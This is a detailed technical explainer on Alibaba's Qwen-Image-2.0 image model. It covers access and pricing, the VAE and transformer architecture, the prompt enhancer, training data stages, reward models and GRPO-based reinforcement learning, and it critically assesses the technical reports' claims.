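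Alibaba also made the stronger claim that progress in generation carries over to editing because both use the same weights. There is good reason to expect some carryover, because this kind of editor regenerates the whole picture from noise. If training on posters teaches the network to draw the character 稽 correctly, it can use the same knowledge when a user wants to add that character to a photograph.

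But an editor also has to leave most of the picture unchanged, and training on generation doesn't teach that. A network trained to produce smoother skin and more dramatic light may make the same changes to a face the user wanted to keep. The two tasks also share a limited number of parameters, so heavy training on one could make the model worse at the other. Meituan's engineers had a similar concern when they started their editor from a half-finished generator.

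Neither the launch pictures nor a comparison with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 can test this claim, because the pictures don't isolate the effect of the merger, and the encoder and the size of the transformer changed at the same time. A better test would train two models of the same size on the same editing examples and give only one of them generation examples as well. If that one edited better, the claim would be right, at least for the data in the test. The test would also have to control for the amount of computation, since the model with the extra examples would otherwise train for longer.

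A test that needs less compute would train the finished model further on generation alone, for example on images with a lot of text. The team could score its editing before and after, measuring separately how well it follows the instruction and how well it preserves the rest of the picture. If the claim is right, the first score should rise, and the second would show whether the model had become worse at preservation. Alibaba published neither kind of experiment at the launch. When the team later refined the model with reinforcement learning, it trained separate versions for generation and editing and then merged them, which suggests that it didn't expect the gains to carry over by themselves.

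### Access, prices and the Pro version

At first, developers could apply for an invitation to a test version of the API, which let their software send requests to the model on Alibaba Cloud. Everybody else could try the model for free in Qwen Chat.

The free service also used a language model and content filters, so it differed slightly from direct access to Qwen-Image-2.0. One user gave it the Wikipedia article on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and asked for an infographic with a timeline and the estimated number of victims, but received a content warning. The error message named Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's language models, so the request may never have reached the image model.

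Alibaba also sells a higher tier, Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, whose first dated version is from 3 March 2026. Alibaba Cloud advertises it as having the best text rendering and the most lifelike textures in the series. According to inference.sh, Pro has the same architecture and features as the standard model, but follows complex prompts better and takes more computing time. The standard model is meant for users who care more about speed and cost.

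Pro costs 0.5 yuan (about 7 US cents) per image in Alibaba Cloud's Beijing region and 0.55 yuan in Singapore. It is also available through resellers such as ModelsLab, which added it on 4 March and lists it as a closed-source model at 7.5 cents (*Qwen Image 2.0 Pro Text To Image*, 2026). Alibaba Cloud's standard limit is two requests a minute. At one image per request, 50 versions of a poster would cost 25 yuan in Beijing and take about 25 minutes. That is cheap for a single designer, but the limit makes the service impractical for a website with many users unless Alibaba raises it.

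The name "Pro" covers several versions of the model. After the March version, Alibaba Cloud lists others from 22 April and 22 June 2026. It says the April version produces better textures, lighting and materials than the March one, has more even quality across artistic styles and supports text in several languages. Customers who request Pro without a date get the equivalent of the April version, even though the June one is newer. Test results for Pro are therefore hard to compare unless the testers say which version they used.

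Alibaba did not release the weights in February, but the model's small size still attracted attention in LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run AI models on their own computers. The transformer would need only about 14 GB of memory, so it could run on good consumer graphics cards. Most members expected Alibaba to publish the weights soon, as it had with the earlier Qwen image models. In September, Alibaba open-sourced a successor, as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026).

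## The architecture disclosed in May 2026

The Qwen team published the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* on 11 May 2026, three months after the launch. The model has the same three parts as its 2025 predecessor: a condition encoder, a VAE and an MMDiT. The team changed all three and added a prompt enhancer that serves both generation and editing.

The report gives reasons for most of these changes but little evidence of their effects. The only table in its architecture chapter compares the VAE with other VAEs. The chapter has no ablations (experiments that remove or change one component and measure the difference), so it is hard to tell how much each choice contributed to image quality.

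### What the 7 billion parameters include

The advertised 7 billion parameters are those of the MMDiT alone. The technical report doesn't give this figure, and it identifies the encoder only as Qwen3-VL, which comes in several sizes. PixVerse, an AI video company, lists an 8-billion-parameter encoder and a 7-billion-parameter "diffusion decoder". This decoder must be the MMDiT, because the VAE is much smaller, with 79 million parameters in its encoder and 259 million in its decoder.

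| Part | Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen-Image-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition encoder | 7 billion | 8 billion |
| MMDiT | 20 billion | 7 billion |
| VAE | 0.13 billion | 0.34 billion |
| Total | 27.1 billion | 15.3 billion |

The MMDiT shrank by 65%, but the whole system shrank by only about 44%, from 54 GB of memory to about 31 GB at two bytes per parameter. The 14 GB that appealed to owners of consumer graphics cards covers only the MMDiT. The encoder needs another 16 GB, unless the software unloads it once it has processed the prompt. The same applies to Qwen-Image-2.1, the successor from September. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a set of compressed versions, contains only the denoising network, so users must add the VAE and the Qwen3-VL encoder separately.

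People who both generate and edit images save more storage. In 2025 they needed two MMDiTs, so even with a shared encoder and VAE they had to store about 47 billion parameters, three times as many as Qwen-Image-2.0 requires.

The prompt enhancer adds 9 billion parameters, which brings the total to about 24 billion. The 27 billion figure for the 2025 system doesn't include its hosted prompt enhancers. In principle, a user who writes detailed prompts can do without the enhancer.

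### A VAE with sixteenfold compression

The new VAE reduces an image's height and width sixteenfold, compared with eightfold for the old one. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, from the same month, explains the method in more detail. It covers a series of finished VAEs, while Qwen-Image-2.0 uses an intermediate version from the same project, so their scores differ slightly.

Both reports describe a conflict between compression, fidelity and what the team calls diffusability, the ease with which a diffusion model can learn to produce the latents. Stronger compression leaves fewer positions to describe the same image, so fine detail disappears. Storing more numbers at each position can preserve the detail, but the diffusion model then has to predict them all. If the numbers follow no simple pattern, the model learns slowly and produces worse images.

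For a 2048 × 2048 pixel image, the old VAE produces a grid of 256 × 256 positions with 16 numbers each. The new one produces 128 × 128 positions with 64 numbers each. Both grids contain 1,048,576 numbers, but the new grid has a quarter as many positions. The longer list of numbers at each position adds almost no computation to the transformer, because its first layer converts every token to a fixed length.

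With a quarter of the latent positions, Qwen-Image-2.0 may use a quarter as many tokens as the 2025 model or just as many, depending on how its transformer groups the positions. The 2025 transformer groups 2 × 2 positions into one token, as the settings in Hugging Face's *QwenImageTransformer2DModel* confirm, so it would turn the 2048-pixel image into 128 × 128 tokens, or 16,384, with 64 numbers each. If Qwen-Image-2.0 makes one token from each position, it has the same number of tokens, also with 64 numbers each. If it groups 2 × 2 positions too, the number falls to 4,096, which would cut the computation for attention (the comparison of tokens with one another) to a sixteenth. Each token would then cover 32 × 32 pixels, more than a whole letter of small print.

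The technical report doesn't say which of these the team chose. In its experiments for the VAE report, the team grouped 2 × 2 positions with eightfold VAEs and used single positions with sixteenfold ones. If Qwen-Image-2.0 does the same, its token sequence is as long as Qwen-Image's, despite the stronger compression. Qwen-Image merges four neighbouring positions by stacking their numbers at the transformer's input, whereas the new VAE can learn how to combine them. Some newer models still use the old arrangement. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model that groups 2 × 2 positions so that each token covers 16 × 16 pixels.

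#### Preserving detail

The team preserved detail partly by using more values per position. It also added shortcuts around the layers that shrink the image. A shortcut rearranges numbers without changing them. For example, four neighbouring pixels with three colour values each become one position with twelve values. The trained layers then only have to learn what to add to this rearranged copy, not how to pass the detail through.

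For the VAE report, the team trained three versions of a sixteenfold VAE from scratch: one without shortcuts, one with local shortcuts, and one with a global shortcut that carries information from the pixels directly to the deeper layers. The version with the global shortcut learned fastest. The technical report mentions shortcuts without specifying the kind, so the VAE in Qwen-Image-2.0 may not have the global one.

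The team trained the VAE on documents and synthetic text, as it had the 2025 decoder. In the finished series, the synthetic characters were 5 to 20 pixels high. VAEs trained only with text on plain backgrounds did poorly on real pictures, where text often lies over a complicated texture, so the team also placed synthetic text on randomly chosen photographs.

The decoder is more than three times as large as the encoder. The encoder processes the training images for the diffusion model, so a small one saves time throughout training. The decoder runs only once for each finished picture, and its size helps it restore fine detail. The finished VAEs contain no attention layers. Attention over individual pixels would need too much memory at high resolution, and the team saw no significant loss of quality without it.

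#### Making the latents easier to learn

The VAE's training loss has three parts:

L = L_recon + λ₁ L_perceptual + λ₂ L_align

The reconstruction loss is the average difference between the original and the restored pixels. The perceptual loss compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures, which reflects visible differences better than comparing pixels alone. The alignment loss, which is new, makes the latent resemble the output of a network trained to recognise content. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two losses.

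For the published VAEs, this network is DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learned from images without labels. DINOv2 computes a list of numbers, f, for each region of the picture, and similar content tends to produce similar lists. A trained matrix W converts the latent z at the same position to the same length. The first term of the alignment loss is the average over all positions of

max(0, 1 − cos(Wz, f) − m)

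The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and m is a margin of tolerance. If the cosine is 0.7, the penalty is 0.2 with a margin of 0.1 and zero with a margin of 0.4. The team starts with a small margin, which forces the latents into an orderly arrangement, and gradually widens it so that the VAE can use more of its capacity for exact detail. A second term compares pairs of positions. If DINOv2 computes similar numbers for two patches of a dog's fur, their latents should be similar too.

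The team compared DINOv2 with three other vision models and found it the most helpful. They also found that a middle layer worked better than the last one, because the middle layer's features vary more smoothly across the picture. The VAE report does not include the scores behind these findings.

The team trained the VAE without two common losses, the adversarial loss and the KL loss. The adversarial loss uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell reconstructed images from real ones while the VAE learns to make them harder to tell apart. This usually makes images sharper but can make training unstable. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* had already found that the discriminator stopped giving useful guidance once the reconstructions were good enough, and the new report calls the loss largely redundant in large-scale training. The KL loss pushes the latents towards a normal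 distribution, or bell curve. DINOv2's features don't follow a bell curve, so the KL loss would conflict with training the latents to match them. Strictly speaking, an autoencoder without the KL loss is no longer variational, but the team kept the name.

To measure diffusability, the team trained the same type of diffusion transformer on small ImageNet pictures with the latents of many different VAEs. It then computed the FID of the generated pictures, without guidance. Lower is better for the FID and higher for the other two measures:

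| VAE | Numbers per position | PSNR on photos | Characters preserved | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (eightfold) | 16 | 33.4 dB | 90.7% | 17.7 |
| VA-VAE (sixteenfold) | 32 | 27.8 dB | 34.9% | 6.0 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 (sixteenfold) | 64 | 32.7 dB | 92.4% | 9.5 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 (sixteenfold) | 128 | 35.9 dB | 96.2% | 10.3 |

Because of the 2 × 2 grouping, the transformer received 256 tokens of 64 numbers each from Qwen-Image's VAE, the same as from the new VAE with 64 numbers per position. Yet the FID fell from 17.7 with the old VAE to 9.5 with the new one. The number of tokens can't explain this improvement, so the new latents must be easier to learn. The team credits the alignment loss, which is plausible, but the two VAEs also differ in structure and training data.

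Doubling the 64 numbers to 128 improved the reconstructions but made the FID slightly worse, as expected from the conflict between fidelity and diffusability. VA-VAE, the academic model from which the Qwen team took the idea of alignment, is an extreme case of this conflict. Its latents were the easiest of the four to learn, but it lost about two thirds of the characters.

*i1* (2026), a study of how to train text-to-image models, found the same pattern with written prompts. A model with VA-VAE scored 85.1 on DPG-Bench, compared with 83.3 for the same recipe with Qwen-Image's VAE, but only 0.126 on a test of long text, compared with 0.266. The study suggests that poor reconstruction caused the lower text score, since VA-VAE learned from ImageNet, which has few pictures with text. Text is Qwen-Image-2.0's main selling point, so the Qwen team had good reason to relax the alignment during training.

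#### How well the new VAE restores images

The technical report compares the VAE in Qwen-Image-2.0 with nine others. These are the PSNR scores, in decibels, of seven of the ten:

| VAE | Compression | Photos | Images of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | eightfold | 31.29 | 26.77 |
| FLUX.1-dev | eightfold | 32.84 | 32.65 |
| HunyuanVideo | eightfold | 33.21 | 32.83 |
| Qwen-Image | eightfold | 33.42 | 36.63 |
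| HunyuanImage-3.0 | sixteenfold | 31.08 | 29.23 |
| Stepvideo-T2V | sixteenfold | 31.54 | 29.62 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | sixteenfold | 33.42 | 32.81 |

On photos, the new VAE matches Qwen-Image's VAE and beats every other rival in the comparison, including those that compress less. On images of text, it is about as good as the best eightfold rivals but clearly worse than Qwen-Image's. The drop from 36.63 to 32.81 dB means that the squared error is about 2.4 times as large, and the typical error rises from about 1.5% to 2.3% of the brightness range. The report doesn't comment on this loss but emphasises that the new VAE has the best scores at sixteenfold compression.

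That claim depends on the choice of rivals. The table leaves out the VAE of FLUX.2, which the VAE report lists as a sixteenfold model with 128 numbers per position. It scored 34.34 dB on photos, in a test where Qwen-Image's VAE again scored 33.42 dB. FLUX.2's VAE reconstructs photos more accurately, but it also stores twice as many numbers, so its higher score doesn't mean its design is better.

The lower score on text may not mean that characters are harder to read. On the document test in the VAE report, the new VAE with 64 numbers per position scored higher than Qwen-Image's on PSNR (26.0 dB against 24.9 dB) and preserved slightly more characters. The two results may differ because Qwen-Image's decoder was trained on an in-house collection similar to the one in the technical report's test, or because the finished VAE is better at text than the intermediate version used in Qwen-Image-2.0.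 The team hasn't published a character score for the intermediate version, which would show whether its characters are harder to read.

A VAE that preserves text also doesn't ensure that the diffusion model will draw it correctly. In the VAE report, FLUX.2's VAE preserves more characters than Qwen-Image's (95% compared with 91%), but the model in *i1* drew long text less accurately with FLUX.2's VAE than with Qwen-Image's (0.211 compared with 0.266).

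### One sequence for text and images

When Qwen-Image-2.0 edits a picture, Qwen3-VL processes the source picture and the instruction and computes a set of numbers for each, h_x for the picture and h_y for the instruction. The program then replaces h_x with the VAE's latent of the picture, E_x, and joins the two:

h = Concat(E_x, h_y)

The sequence must also contain the noisy latent of the new picture, although the formula omits it. Suppose the user wants a green window frame in a café picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels. If each latent position becomes a token, the MMDiT processes 4,096 clean tokens from the old picture, 4,096 noisy tokens for the new one and a small number for the instruction. MSRoPE supplies the positions, as in the 2025 model. A second source picture adds more clean tokens, so the same format works for edits that combine several images.

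The 2025 model kept both representations of the source picture. In the new model, information from Qwen3-VL about the picture can reach the MMDiT only through the tokens of the instruction. The encoder processes the picture before the instruction, and each token can draw on the tokens before it, so the numbers for "window frame" can contain information about the frame in that picture.

The report doesn't explain why the team dropped h_x. Dropping it shortens the sequence, which reduces computation. The alignment loss may also have made the encoder's representation less necessary, since the loss adds information about content to the VAE's latents. To test this, the team could train a second model that keeps h_x and compare how well the two edit, especially when an edit changes the whole picture, such as showing an object from behind.

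### Changes inside the transformer

A diffusion transformer has to work differently at different noise levels. Modulation makes this possible by adjusting the signals h in each block with factors that depend on the noise level. The usual method multiplies the signal by one factor and adds another, while Qwen-Image-2.0 only multiplies:

usual: h′ = αh + β

Qwen-Image-2.0: h′ = αh

With α = 1.5 and β = 4, the usual formula turns signals of 2 and 0 into 7 and 4, while the new one turns them into 3 and 0. The offset β adds the same amount whatever a token contains, so it can make many signals large at once, whereas multiplication leaves a zero at zero. The team says this change helped stabilise training, together with SwiGLU and an attention-layer normalisation step that the 2025 model already had, but it doesn't separate the three effects.

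Modulation also accounts for about a third of the parameters in the 2025 model. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives the dimensions of its MMDiT: 60 blocks, 24 attention heads of 128 numbers each (3,072 in total) and an inner layer of 12,288. In a standard MMDiT block, attention has 4 × 3,072² weights and the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, has 2 × 3,072 × 12,288. For image tokens, that makes about 113 million weights per block, or 6.8 billion over 60 blocks. The separate weights for text tokens add another 6.8 billion. Modulation, with six lists of factors per block for each kind of token, adds a further 6.8 billion. The total is 20.4 billion, which matches the advertised size.

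An image token in the 2025 model therefore passed through only about a third of the 20 billion parameters. The modulation factors depend on the noise level, so the program computes them once per step rather than for every token. The new report calls its MMDiT a unified stream, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4* describes it as a single stream of text and image tokens. If both kinds of token now share all their weights, an image token passes through up to 7 billion parameters, about as many as before.

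In that case, the smaller transformer saves a lot of memory but hardly any computation per token. The simpler modulation would explain part of the reduction in size. Without the offsets, each block needs four lists of factors instead of six, which would have saved about 2.3 billion parameters in the 2025 design. The report claims faster inference but gives no timings to show how much the architecture contributes.

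The other change, SwiGLU, addresses a problem that the team observed when it trained the model on text and images together. Some signals in the network became extremely large, and neurons saturated early in training. A saturated neuron hardly responds to changes in its input, so further training can't easily correct it. The team therefore changed the feed-forward layers to

h = Φ₁(x) ⊗ σ(Φ₂(x)), where σ(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u))

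Φ₁ and Φ₂ are two trained projections of the same input, and ⊗ multiplies their results element by element. The second projection works as a gate for the first. Suppose Φ₁ produces a large value, 50. If Φ₂ produces −6, the gate is about −0.015 and the output is −0.7. If Φ₂ produces 2, the gate is 1.76 and the output is 88. The network can thus learn to suppress a large signal where it is unhelpful.

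SwiGLU's formula doesn't guarantee that values stay in a workable range, although The Decoder writes that SwiGLU keeps them there. Its output has no upper limit, and when the gate is wide open, doubling the input makes the output about four times as large. Plotting the largest signals during training with and without SwiGLU could show whether it solved the problem, but the report contains no such plot.

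### The prompt enhancer

The team built the new prompt enhancer, which turns short requests into detailed prompts, from the language model Qwen3.5-9B.

Training it required many pairs of prompts, one short and one detailed. The team already had detailed image descriptions, so it removed information from them to create the short prompts. Suppose a description reads: "A café window on a rainy evening, lit warmly from inside. At the lower left hangs a chalkboard in a wooden frame, with 'fresh orange juice' in rounded white handwriting." A language model first classifies the description as general, portrait, text or complex text. This one would probably count as text.

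The program then randomly picks some of the removal methods that suit the category. It might delete the lighting, then the chalkboard's position and frame, and then make the language more casual, leaving "cafe window with a chalkboard saying fresh orange juice". Because the removed details are known, the program can also record the steps in reverse as a reasoning trace: write out the request properly, decide where the chalkboard should hang and what it should look like, then choose the light. The enhancer learns to start from the short prompt, work through the trace and arrive at the original description.

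The random choice of methods makes the training prompts as varied as real requests, some of which leave out only the lighting while others leave out nearly everything. The team can also control how vague the prompts are by adjusting how often each method occurs. But the enhancer can't recover the missing details with certainty, because nothing in the short prompt suggests a rainy evening. It learns to add plausible details, so a user with a particular picture in mind still has to describe it.

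Editing needs a different approach because the source picture already shows most of the details, and an enhancer that adds its own could change things the user wanted to keep. For editing examples, the team had a multimodal language model summarise long edit descriptions as short instructions, without random removal.

The team added a second stage of training because imitating descriptions doesn't ensure that the image model will draw better pictures from them. This stage uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The enhancer writes several versions of a prompt, and an image generator draws a picture from each. Multimodal language models score the pictures for visual consistency and beauty, and fixed rules check the text. Training then makes the versions with the best scores more likely. The generator's weights stay frozen, so any improvement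 has to come from the wording. The enhancer also adapts to that generator's strengths and weaknesses, so it may be less useful with another.

A model that scores beauty may give higher scores to images with dramatic light and rich decoration, so the enhancer could learn to add them even when the user asks for something plain. The consistency score should counteract this, but the report doesn't give the weights of the rewards or measure how often the enhancer changes the meaning of a request.

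The report says that the enhancer consistently improves image quality, prompt following and reasoning. Its evidence is four pairs of pictures, made with and without the enhancer. One prompt asks for an ink painting with the complete text of the classical poem *Yellow Crane Tower*, but gives only the title. Another asks for a 4 × 4 sudoku with three empty cells. A language model can do the difficult part of both tasks by writing out the poem or working out a valid grid, so the image model only has to copy the result. Anyone comparing Qwen-Image-2.0 with a rival on such tasks therefore needs to know whether each model used an enhancer.

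## Data, training and the four-step version

Alibaba's team trained Qwen-Image-2.0 in three phases on captioned images and example edits, then used reinforcement learning. The team also trained a faster version that makes a picture with four passes through the network instead of 80. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* explains these methods, but the team did not disclose where the images came from, how many there were or how much computing power the training took.

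### Four kinds of caption

The training images for generation include photographs, graphic design, art and synthetic images. Each editing example consists of an instruction, one or more source images and the desired result. Some edits change a colour, background, style or piece of text in a single image. Others combine several images, for example to put the same person into a new scene.

An image model can only learn to connect a word with a shape if the captions mention both. If the caption of a café photo leaves out the writing on the chalkboard, the network sees letters that have no link to the prompt. The team used four kinds of caption for different kinds of image. It published no samples, so the examples here are only illustrations:

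| Caption | Suited to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any image | A café window on a rainy evening. At the lower left hangs a chalkboard that reads "fresh orange juice". |
| Text | Slides, comics, posters, teaching materials | A menu in two columns. The left one has the heading "Drinks" in green capitals, and below it "Orange juice 4.50" and "Tea 3.00". |
| Knowledge | Images that need background information | The Yellow Crane Tower in Wuhan, the subject of a Tang dynasty poem by Cui Hao. The tower has yellow roofs and stands on a hill. |
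| Structured | Flowcharts, relation graphs, diagrams | Boxes: order, payment, delivery. Arrows: order to payment, payment to delivery. Colour of payment: red. |

General captions vary in length and language, so the model is trained on both short and detailed descriptions. For a diagram, structured captions record which box leads to which, a detail missing from a description like "several boxes joined by arrows".

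Knowledge captions address a weakness in the 2025 data. Qwen2.5-VL wrote many of those captions but could not identify every cartoon character. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the team therefore kept some of the original website captions, which were less reliable but gave the names of characters and plants. A model trained only on the caption "a tower with yellow roofs" can't draw the Yellow Crane Tower when asked for it by name. However, wrong background information would teach the model a wrong connection, and the team doesn't explain how it obtained or checked the information in its knowledge captions. The team also didn't publish an experiment that leaves out one kind of caption, so the benefit of each kind is unknown.

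### Six stages of data

The team raised the resolution in stages and added new kinds of data and new filters along the way:

| Stage | Resolution (pixels) | New data | New filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | Captioned images | Broken files, resolution, duplicates, sexual or offensive content, rotation, entropy, CLIP, caption length |
| 2 | 256 | Editing examples | None |
| 3 | 512 | Synthetic data | None |
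| 4 | 512 and 1024 | Larger images | Resolution, image quality, beauty, compression damage |
| 5 | 512, 1024 and 2048 | The largest images | Stricter resolution limit |
| 6 | 512, 1024 and 2048 | A small, carefully selected set | Earlier filters with stricter thresholds, to remove poor images and correct imbalances |

Entropy measures how much information a picture contains, so the entropy filter removes nearly blank pages at one extreme and images that resemble noise at the other. CLIP converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and text match. The CLIP filter discards pairs with low similarity, such as a photo of a dog with a caption about a car.

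As in 2025, training began with small images. This saves a lot of computation, because a 2048 × 2048 image has 64 times as many pixels as a 256 × 256 one.

The 2025 procedure had seven stages, and its filters against very dense and very small text don't appear in the new list. Dropping them would make sense for a model that has to draw whole pages of text. But the team based the new procedure on the old one, so it may have kept some of them without listing them.

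It is also unclear what the synthetic data in stage 3 contains. In 2025, the team excluded pictures made by other AI models, but the new report doesn't repeat this rule. If the team dropped it, Qwen-Image-2.0 may have learned some of its style and some of its mistakes from those pictures.

### Sending failures back into training

The team collects the model's failures from standard tests, targeted searches for bad results, and users. An automated system, which the team calls a data flywheel, then assigns each failure one of three remedies.

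Suppose the model often draws hands with six fingers although its training data contains plenty of normal hands. The system addresses this through reinforcement learning by adjusting the rewards. If the model can't draw a hurdy-gurdy, the cause may be missing knowledge. A search engine then checks whether the training data contains too few similar examples and retrieves related prompts and images for the next round of training. People review this new data, which is the only manual step in the loop. If the model can draw the instrument but misinterprets a vague request, the fix is for the prompt enhancer to rewrite the request better.

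After each round, the team tests the new model and the loop starts again. The loop depends on finding the right cause of each error, which can be difficult. A wrong stroke in 稽 could come from too few examples of the character, a reward that doesn't penalize the error or an ambiguous prompt. The team doesn't explain how the system identifies the cause, how often it is right or how much the model improved in each round.

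The loop could also make some test scores misleading. If the system finds failures on a standard test and adds similar examples to the training data, the score on that test may rise more than the model's general ability. The report doesn't name the tests used in the loop, so outsiders can't tell which scores this might affect.

### The training schedule

The technical report gives these settings for the three phases of ordinary training:

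| | Pre-training | Continual pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| Resolution (pixels) | 256 / 512 | 512 / 1024 / 2048 | 512 / 1024 / 2048 |
| Examples per step (batch size) | 32,000 / 16,000 | 16,000 / 8,000 / 4,000 | 16,000 / 8,000 / 4,000 |
| Generation examples | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Editing examples | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
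| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | Adam |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gradient limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Examples without a prompt | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Judging by the resolutions, pre-training covers data stages 1 to 3, continual pre-training stages 4 and 5, and fine-tuning stage 6. In each step, the program calculates the error on one batch of examples and adjusts the weights. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment and falls to a tenth of its initial value by the last phase, when the team wanted to make the pictures more beautiful without erasing what the model had learned. The gradient limit prevents an unusual batch from causing a very large change, and weight decay keeps the weights from growing too large.

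We can also estimate from the table that the network processed between 11.2 and 22.4 billion images in pre-training, counting repeats. The lower figure assumes that all 700,000 steps used 512-pixel images, with 16,000 per step, and the higher one assumes 256-pixel images, with 32,000 per step. The team used both sizes but didn't say for how many steps each. If the collection held 2 billion images, for instance, each would have come up about 6 to 11 times on average.

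Continual pre-training added another 1 to 4 billion image presentations, and fine-tuning added only 40 to 160 million. But the later images were larger. Each time the resolution doubles, an image has four times as many pixels and the batch size halves, so a step at 2048 pixels processes eight times as many pixels as a step at 256. Continual pre-training may therefore have needed more computation than pre-training, even though it had about a third as many steps.

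The share of editing examples rises from 10% to 30%, though the 10% can't apply to all of pre-training, since stage 1 contains no edits. The team doesn't report results for other shares, which might have shown how much generation and editing help or hinder each other.

Alibaba has not disclosed how much computation training took, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For 7 billion parameters, the total is between 10²³ and 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, depending on the mix of resolutions and on whether the transformer groups latent positions into larger tokens. This leaves out the attention computation, the condition encoder, the source pictures in editing examples and any experiments before the final run.

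### Reward models

Flow matching trains the network to minimise a numerical error, which doesn't always match what people notice. A sixth finger covers few pixels and may add less to the error than a slightly wrong shade across the whole sky. The team therefore continued training with reinforcement learning, in which other networks, called reward models, score the finished pictures.

Three reward models score generated images. One rates beauty, including composition, light and texture. Another checks whether the image matches the prompt, and the third rates how people are depicted, especially their anatomy, faces, skin and hair. For edits, one reward model checks whether the image model followed the instruction, and another checks whether it preserved everything else.

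To build these models, the team fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models to score each picture from 1 to 5, as human annotators had done (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*). The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If a picture has a 10% chance of a 3, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, its reward is 4.2.

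The team also trained a reward model on pairs of pictures, with annotators marking only the better one. Xu and colleagues show examples in which image models trained with the individual scores produced finer textures and fewer faults. They attribute this to the scores, which measure how good a picture is and not just which of two is better. However, the annotators who compared pairs also had different instructions, which ranked matching the prompt above beauty, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

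The reward for matching the prompt prioritizes the presence and number of objects, followed by their attributes, positions and actions. A picture that fails on the most important points gets a low score, however well it does on the others. For edits, the team added a separate network that compares faces, because the vision-language model missed small changes in a person's identity.

None of the five rewards specifically measures spelling. For prompts about typography, the team gives more weight to the reward for matching the prompt. That may catch spelling mistakes, but vision-language models can overlook errors in rare characters. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct reward, which uses text-recognition software and subtracts the share of characters that would need correcting.

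The reward for people may also reflect its annotators' taste. They rated how attractive the faces were, so training may make people in the pictures better-looking even when the prompt describes somebody ordinary. Xu and colleagues don't measure whether this happens.

### GRPO for a diffusion model

The team uses a form of GRPO, the method that also trains the prompt enhancer. Suppose the image model draws four versions of the café window and a reward model gives them 2, 3, 3 and 4 points. The advantage of each picture is

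A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

R_i is the reward for picture i, μ is the group's mean reward (3) and σ is the standard deviation (0.71), so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training should make the model more likely to draw pictures like the fourth and less likely to draw ones like the first.

This is simple for a language model, which computes a probability for every token it writes. The usual sampler for flow matching has no such probabilities, because the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. Liu and colleagues added a little fresh noise at every denoising step and corrected the predicted velocity so that the pictures as a whole keep the same distribution. The result of each step is then a random draw from a bell curve around the network's prediction, and the program can calculate the probability of that draw.

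After a change to the weights, the program calculates the probability of the same draw again. The ratio r is the new probability divided by the old one, and training maximises the average over all pictures and steps of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function keeps r within a narrow range so that the model doesn't change too much at once. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1.4, making a step 10% more probable raises the result from 1.4 to 1.54. At 20% it reaches 1.68, and further increases in probability don't raise it. With this method, Liu and colleagues raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy on short texts from 59% to 92%.

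Alibaba's version must differ from this, because Xu and colleagues generate their training pictures with a deterministic 40-step sampler, which doesn't provide the probabilities that the ratio needs. They also describe a method from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that works with any sampler. It mixes the finished picture with noise again, as in ordinary training, and calculates the true velocity. The network learns to predict this velocity if the picture is good, and to shift its prediction away from it if the picture is bad. If the old network predicted 5 and the velocity for a bad picture is 6, the new target in the simplest setting is 4. Alibaba names both methods as influences but doesn't give the exact loss it used.

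#### Preventing the model from exploiting its rewards

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so an image model can learn to get high scores with pictures that people dislike. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) observed that the reward used in training kept rising while image quality and agreement with the prompt fell. They traced part of the problem to the ratio r, which tends to be below 1 in diffusion models. The ratio for good pictures therefore rarely reaches the upper limit, so the clip function doesn't restrain their updates as intended.

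Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they trained on all 40 denoising steps, and the pictures got worse within a few rounds. They now train on a selection of steps, mostly the early, noisy ones, which determine the image's layout and content. This slows reward hacking but doesn't rule it out.

The program combines several rewards by calculating an advantage for each and taking a weighted average. This prevents a reward with a wide range of scores from dominating the others, but it can also exaggerate tiny differences. For example, if three pictures score 4.0 for beauty and the fourth scores 4.1, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.7. The team reduces this risk by removing prompts for which all the pictures have similar combined scores. It also gives each category of prompt its own weights, so that the reward for people counts for more in portraits, and adjusts the weights during training.

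#### Guidance when sampling, but not when updating

The team uses classifier-free guidance when generating images for scoring, but not when updating the weights. The update uses only the prediction made with the prompt.

Xu and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. When they used guidance in both phases, training became unstable and the model eventually produced incoherent images. When they used none, the rewards rose steadily, but the model lost artistic styles and could no longer draw well-known people. They suspect that the base model needs guidance to express everything it has learned. Guided images are also closer to what users will see, so their scores are more useful.

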